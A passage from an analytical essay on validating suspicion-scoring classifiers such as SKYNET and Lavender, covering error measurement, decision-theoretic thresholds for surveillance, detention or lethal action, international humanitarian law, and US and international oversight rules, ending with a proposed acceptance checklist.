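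The phone model missed 53% of its targets in the eligible areas, but the alternatives would have missed between 59% and 78%. In a simulated national programme it missed 50%, slightly more than the 48% that the government would have missed by paying agricultural workers. A means test based on household interviews would have missed 37%, but the government lacked the household register needed to run one.

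Even these figures depend on imperfect measurements. Only 35% of the people selected for the telephone survey completed it, so the researchers gave more weight to respondents from groups that had responded less often. They could not measure spending by telephone, so they estimated it from answers about possessions and family members, using a formula that explained 48% of the variation in spending. The formula also included a person's region, which gave an advantage to the alternative of paying everyone in the poorest regions. In the national survey, interviewers measured spending directly.

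The researchers also found that precision fell by 10–14% when the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, enough to cancel most of the advantage over choosing people by area. They could detect this decline because they had surveys from two periods.

Later evaluations have been less favourable. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) tested the approach in southern Bangladesh in 2023 against detailed spending surveys of about 5,000 households. In identifying the poorest 21% of households, the phone model had precision and recall of 32%, compared with 52% for a means test, 26% when communities chose the recipients and 21% for random selection. The phone model was much cheaper than the means test, but the researchers calculated that the means test would still have done more good in Bangladesh. In Togo, where a means test cost more per household,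 they calculated that the phone model would have done slightly more good.

GiveDirectly, the charity that worked on both programmes, says in *Five things we've learned using mobile data and AI/ML to identify people* (2025) that the phone-based approach "often outperforms traditional methods". It was more accurate than community selection in Bangladesh, but less accurate than the means test in both countries. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* reports a randomised trial of cash payments in Togo, in which surveys showed that recipients' view of their own economic status had improved, but estimates from phone data did not show similar benefits. A model that had been shown to distinguish richer people from poorer ones could not reliably detect changes in the same people's lives.

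The researchers could find all these weaknesses because interviewers can measure household spending. They could sample people at random, and because nearly three in ten people counted as poor, a few thousand interviews included plenty of positives. Mistakes were also reversible, since a family that the model wrongly left out could still answer a survey, and the government could pay them later. An agency searching for couriers could also draw a random sample, but it has none of the other advantages.

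### The methods compared

| Method | What it estimates | Main assumption | How to see that the assumption has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds | A range for precision, recall or the false alarm rate | Each added limit, such as a cap on the base rate, is true | The data fall outside what the limits allow |
| Known-negative test | False alarm rate in the groups tested, and a ceiling on precision | The groups contain almost no positives, and the builders cannot exempt them | A fresh group has a much higher flag rate, or investigators find positives among the volunteers |
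| Planted positives | Whether the system can detect a particular pattern | The imitators behave like real positives | Real positives found later have lower scores than the planted ones |
| Frozen scores and later-revealed positives | Recall | The discoveries did not depend on phone data, and the people found are typical | Recall differs sharply between methods of discovery |
| Latent-class model | Base rates, and each source's recall and false alarm rate | The sources make unrelated mistakes, at the same rates in every group | An added source or group does not fit, or the results change greatly when the evaluator leaves one source out |
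| Prediction-powered inference | Precision or the base rate, with a smaller margin of error | The labelled sample is random and its labels are correct | Many people in the sample refuse or remain unresolved, or reviewers mislabel planted cases |
| Sampling by score group | Precision in each group, and recall if the sample of low scorers is large enough | Everyone has a known chance of selection, and the labels are correct | Investigators could not reach many of the people selected, or repeat checks of the same people disagree |

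## Deciding whether the evidence is good enough to act

A 20% chance that someone is a courier may justify reading his phone records but not killing him. Decision theory has a simple rule for choosing an action based on a probability and the harm that errors would cause. The laws of war then limit what the rule can justify.

### The cost rule

Suppose a flagged person has a probability p of being a correct match. Let C1 be the harm of acting against someone who is not a match, and C2 the harm of holding back from someone who is. Acting does wrongful harm only if the match is wrong, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × C1. The expected harm of holding back is p × C2. Acting is the less harmful choice when p × C2 is greater than (1 − p) × C1, which rearranges to:

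p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

If acting wrongly is 99 times worse than wrongly holding back, acting requires a probability of being right of at least 99 ÷ (99 + 1), or 99%. If the two errors are equally bad, the required probability is 50%. The ratios in this table are invented, but they show how much the required probability varies with the action.

| Action | Harm of acting wrongly, relative to wrongly holding back | Minimum probability |
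|---|---|---|
| Reading a person's phone records | One-twentieth | 5% |
| Questioning | Half | 33% |
| Detaining | 9 times | 90% |
| Killing | 99 times | 99% |

If 1,000 of the 55 million phones scored in Pakistan belonged to couriers, the better of SKYNET's two random forests had a precision of about 11%. By these ratios, that precision would justify reading the flagged phones' records but not questioning their users.

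The ratios are moral and political judgements, so a named official should set them in writing before anyone sees the list. The official also has to consider the agency's alternatives to a strike. If surveillance would prevent half of the harm a fighter might cause, not striking a fighter leads to only half as much harm, and the probability that someone is a fighter required to justify killing them rises from 99% to 99.5%.

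The risk to bystanders raises the bar further because a strike harms them whether or not the match is right. If B is the expected harm to bystanders, the bar becomes (C1 + B) ÷ (C1 + C2). RUSI repeats an allegation that the Israeli army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths to kill a low-ranking militant. Suppose every civilian death counts equally, a strike would kill 15 bystanders, and the militant would otherwise kill 10 people. The bar is then (1 + 15) ÷ (1 + 10), or 145%, so even a perfect classifier could not justify the strike.

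The rule is dangerous because a large enough C2 will justify almost anything. An official who believes that a bomber would do 1,000 times as much harm as one wrongful killing would need only a 0.1% probability that the target is a bomber, and so could attack people who are almost certainly innocent. The rule is therefore best used as a minimum. An action that fails it is unjustified, but one that passes may still be illegal.

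### Why an average for the list is not enough

The 90% reported for Lavender was an average for a list, but the bar applies to each person. If everyone on a list had the same 90% chance of being a correct match, nobody would meet a 99% bar. If the evidence were much stronger for some people than for others, up to about 91% of the people on the list could meet it (0.90 ÷ 0.99). The average does not show which case is closer to the truth, or which people would meet the bar.

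Even when the average probability is higher, some people on the list can still be below the standard for action. Suppose 98% of a list of 37,000 people are certain matches and the other 2% each have a 75% chance of being a match. The average is 99.5%, but 740 people are below the standard and about 185 of them are wrongly flagged.

An analyst can start from the measured precision of the person's score band and then add evidence about that person. The calculation is easiest with odds:

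new odds = old odds × (share of true matches with this evidence ÷ share of wrong matches with it)

Someone who starts 90% sure that a match is correct (odds of 9 to 1) needs evidence 11 times as common among true matches as among wrong ones to reach 99% (odds of 99 to 1). The evidence must be 42 times as common for someone who starts at 70%, and about 800 times as common for someone who starts at 11%. Suppose informants independently name 80% of the true matches and 5% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 16. Their report would raise a 90% probability to 99.3%, but a 70% probability only to 97.4%. Checking that a target is male, as one Israeli officer described, might multiply the odds by about 1.05.

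It is also hard to prove that a score band meets a bar this high. To be 95% confident that precision is at least 99%, reviewers would have to check about 300 randomly chosen people from the band and find no mistakes. The reviewers would also have to be very accurate. If they wrongly rejected 2% of true matches, a perfect list would appear only 98% correct.

### The presumption of civilian status

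The law of war, formally called international humanitarian law, contains no formula for deciding whether evidence is good enough to act on. Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, an attacker who is in doubt about whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as a civilian. Article 57 also requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but both accept some of its rules as custom that binds every state.

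States disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* quotes an older edition of the US Defense Department's law of war manual, in which the department denied that customary law contained any such presumption. The department said a presumption might require more certainty than is realistic in war. It revised the manual in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

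The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a middle position. Because many states objected to a strict reading, it concluded that an attacker must carefully assess whether there are "sufficient indications to warrant an attack". It also noted that states have hardly addressed the question for conflicts with armed groups, the kind in which agencies have used suspicion scores.

None of these texts gives a percentage. Hardly any attack would be lawful if any doubt at all were enough to protect a person, because intelligence is never certain. But if any indication were enough to permit an attack, a high tower count might be sufficient. The cost rule can help by showing what a proposed standard implies. A legal adviser who considers 90% sufficient for killing accepts that killing a civilian is at most nine times as bad as sparing a fighter, and should be willing to defend that ratio.

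The duty to take feasible precautions is easier to apply to validation. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, concludes that commanders need a better technical understanding of such systems and must allow enough time to verify the targets they generate. An audit can help estimate how much checking time it takes to prevent one wrongful attack. If 10% of the targets in a score band are wrong and a two-hour check catches 90% of the mistakes, analysts spend about 22 hours for each wrongful attack they prevent. If 31% are wrong, they spend about seven. A commander who considers the check infeasible should have to see this figure before stating that judgment.

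Elliott made a similar calculation for legal advice. He estimated that about ten Israeli military lawyers were available for targeting decisions at any moment in the first week of the war. At 36 targets an hour, each target would have received about 17 minutes of a lawyer's time, which he thought was too little for careful review. The former military lawyer who criticised his article replied that not every target file needs legal review. But the lawyer, who had reviewed thousands of files, also recalled raising concerns that several times prevented strikes that would have killed civilians. This is good evidence that such reviews are worth doing when there is time.

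Just Security warns that precautions may look less practical when militaries spend heavily on tools that find targets and much less on tools that identify civilians. If an army can generate a thousand names in a day but verify only fifty, it has created much of the time pressure it faces.

### Statistical evidence and individual assessment

On one view, a score can satisfy these rules if it is at least as reliable as the evidence it replaces. Just Security finds no particular legal reason to treat SKYNET's output differently from an informant's report, since both can be wrong. The important thing is how much weight decision-makers give it. If an agency has measured a score's errors, the score could even be better evidence than a tip from an informant whose record nobody has checked.

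Human Rights Watch takes the opposite view of Lavender, arguing that positive-unlabelled learning is inadequate for identifying lawful targets because the criteria come from an algorithm rather than the laws of war. In its view, a suspicion score creates a presumption that someone is a target, when the law presumes he is a civilian. Just Security shares part of this concern. Belonging to a suspect network is not enough to make someone a lawful target. Direct participation in hostilities depends largely on what a person does, whereas metadata mostly records whom he knows and where he goes.

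A hypothetical case illustrates the difference between the two views. An army knows that 95 of the 100 men in a village are fighters, but not which ones. A soldier who picks a man at random has a 95% chance of picking a fighter. In another village, an informant who is right 95% of the time names a particular man. Both men are 95% likely to be fighters, but nobody has assessed the first man individually. The informant would probably have given a different report if the second man had been a civilian, whereas the headcount gives the same reason to pick any of the 100 men in the first village.

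A suspicion score falls between the two. It depends on the man's own records, but a delivery driver with the same records would get the same score. An evaluator should therefore ask how often a civilian who resembles a fighter would produce the same evidence. The answer may be "usually" for a score based on phone use, but it should be "rarely" for a membership record or an intercepted order.

The statistical view and the individual-assessment view both allow analysts to use a score as a lead, and both require any further checks that are feasible. They differ when a high score is the only evidence. The case for individual assessment is stronger there, because a model trained on "affiliation" detects a different class of people from the one the law allows an army to attack, and no public evidence shows that any metadata classifier has reached the accuracy the statistical view would need.

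### Who has to test these systems

The main American rule on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), barely applies to suspicion scores. It requires the military to test autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, including against adversaries who adapt, and to test changes made after the first operational trials. However, paragraph 1.1.b(7) excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". A program that ranks people and sends a list to analysts does not fire anything, so on the most natural reading it is exempt.

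*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right, which would make it subject to the testing duties. But if a person still chose each target, the system would probably count as semi-autonomous and avoid the senior review, in which three top officials must approve a weapon before development and again before use. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of policy, so a policy change alone could make them autonomous.

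A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The deputy secretary can also waive most of the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has been active in drone warfare.

President Trump ordered changes to the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update it. Tan reported that the update was still pending on 24 July, so an evaluator needs to check which version is in force. The memorandum also covers intelligence agencies and is not limited to weapons, so its general requirement for testing and validation applies to a program like SKYNET. It gave officials including the director of the NSA 120 days to submit standard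 testing methods for White House review.

The memorandum sets no maximum error rate and gives no outside body the right to inspect results. It calls for publishing the testing methods only "where appropriate". It also rescinded a 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. Under a framework in that guidance, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist could count as a high-impact use that required extra testing and risk assessment.

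The offices that would do the checking have lost staff or never had enough. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational testing office, which evaluates whether weapons meet Pentagon standards, to 46 people, about half its previous size. The Pentagon also moved that year to close offices it had created to reduce civilian harm. The office in charge of overseeing responsible AI use since 2022 had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to a GAO report covered in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials also told the GAO that AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The projects surveyed included target recognition.

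Suppliers have less power to impose their own limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring them to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Senate panel has approved new rules, but its approval does not make them law.

Outside the United States, the obligations are mostly general or do not apply:

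- **Weapons review.** Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges its parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. States can reasonably disagree about whether a scoring database is a "means or method", and they do not have to publish their reviews.
- **The EU AI Act.** Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. If a police force later used the same classifier for ordinary law enforcement, the Act could apply.
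- **Alliance and national policies.** The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the British standard of "appropriate human oversight" with NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase includes an error rate.
- **International statements.** Forty-two states supported negotiations on autonomous weapons in a joint statement in September 2025. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain endorsed non-binding principles on military AI that included testing. The United States and China did not.

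Outsiders therefore depend for access mainly on national auditors, legislative committees and bodies such as the French commission that oversees surveillance algorithms. People who fear they are on a list are unlikely to learn more, as Ahmad Zaidan's failed lawsuit showed. Most official policies include human approval as a safeguard, but witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that it may not be enough when AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

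### The military case for imperfect aids

Armies collect far more data than analysts can read. RUSI considers it impossible to sort Israel's intelligence on Gaza by hand, and notes that software can reduce mistakes caused by fatigue. A program may save a life by finding a record that clears someone and that a tired analyst would have missed. The critic of Elliott's article thought it reasonable to read the Israeli case as an army using technology to comply with the law and improve its targeting.

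Analysts also make mistakes without a classifier, so rejecting an imperfect one does not eliminate error. Critics who compare a classifier with perfect knowledge are using the wrong baseline. But its defenders need to show both that analysts are more accurate with it than without it, and that they are then accurate enough to act. If, for example, analysts are right about 80% of targets on their own and 90% with the classifier, it is an improvement, but both figures fall short of a 99% standard.

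A program that makes analysts more accurate can still increase the number of mistakes if it also makes them faster. Suppose unaided analysts approve 10 targets a day and 90% of those approvals are correct, while analysts using the program approve 100 and 95% are correct. The error rate halves, but the number of people wrongly approved for attack rises from one a day to five. If Israel did put speed before accuracy, as RUSI concluded, wrongful deaths could have risen even if the error rate fell.

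A fair trial would compare analysts alone, the program alone, and analysts using the program. Each would judge files on people whose status the organisers had established from evidence withheld from all three. The files should include plenty of cleared people whose phone use looks suspicious. The organisers should assign analysts at random, put them under realistic time pressure and let them answer "not enough evidence". To detect a fall from 10% to 5% in the share of cleared people wrongly approved, the trial would again need about 430 cleared people in each group.

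The organisers should report wrongful approvals, missed fighters and hours worked, then multiply the error rates by the number of decisions the army expects to make. They should run the trial twice, once with the number of approvals held equal and once at each group's natural speed. The first run would show whether the program improves judgement, and the second would show whether its speed cancels the benefit.

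### An acceptance form

An official can use this form to approve one version of a system for one action. A new version or a more harmful action needs a new form. The numerical limits are suggestions based on the calculations above.

| Question | Minimum evidence | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| What action will follow a match? | A named action, its written cost ratio and the resulting bar | Approval for surveillance also serves as approval for detention or attack |
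| Does the class justify that action? | A dated definition that a lawyer has compared with the legal test | The class includes people whom the law protects from that action |
| Where did the training labels come from? | The source and supporting evidence for each known positive | Nobody can explain how the agency found them |
| Did the test match the intended use? | Results for this version, population and threshold, on cases kept out of training | The only results come from another version or an easier population |
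| Does each score band meet the bar? | The lower end of the 95% interval, after correcting for reviewers' errors; for a 99% bar, about 300 checks with no mistakes | The builders offer only an average for the whole list |
| Whom does it wrongly flag? | Flag rates for reporters, drivers, aid workers and other people who may look suspicious | Nobody has tested these groups |
| What links this person to the class? | For detention or attack, strong evidence from outside the phone records | The score, or more metadata, is the only evidence |
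| Is this the right person now? | A recent check of who is using the phone | The link between phone and user is an assumption |
| Do reviewers catch mistakes? | Results on planted files of cleared people | Reviewers approve more than 10% of them, or have no time to look for other evidence |
| Is it better than analysts alone? | A trial that reports error rates and total expected mistakes | Faster decisions would produce more wrongful acts than before |
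| What about bystanders and alternatives? | A separate estimate of harm to others, and a reason why a milder action will not do | Expected harm to bystanders exceeds the harm that acting would prevent |
| Who can inspect the system and halt it? | An outside body with access to the files, and a named official with power to stop use | Only the builders and users can see the results |
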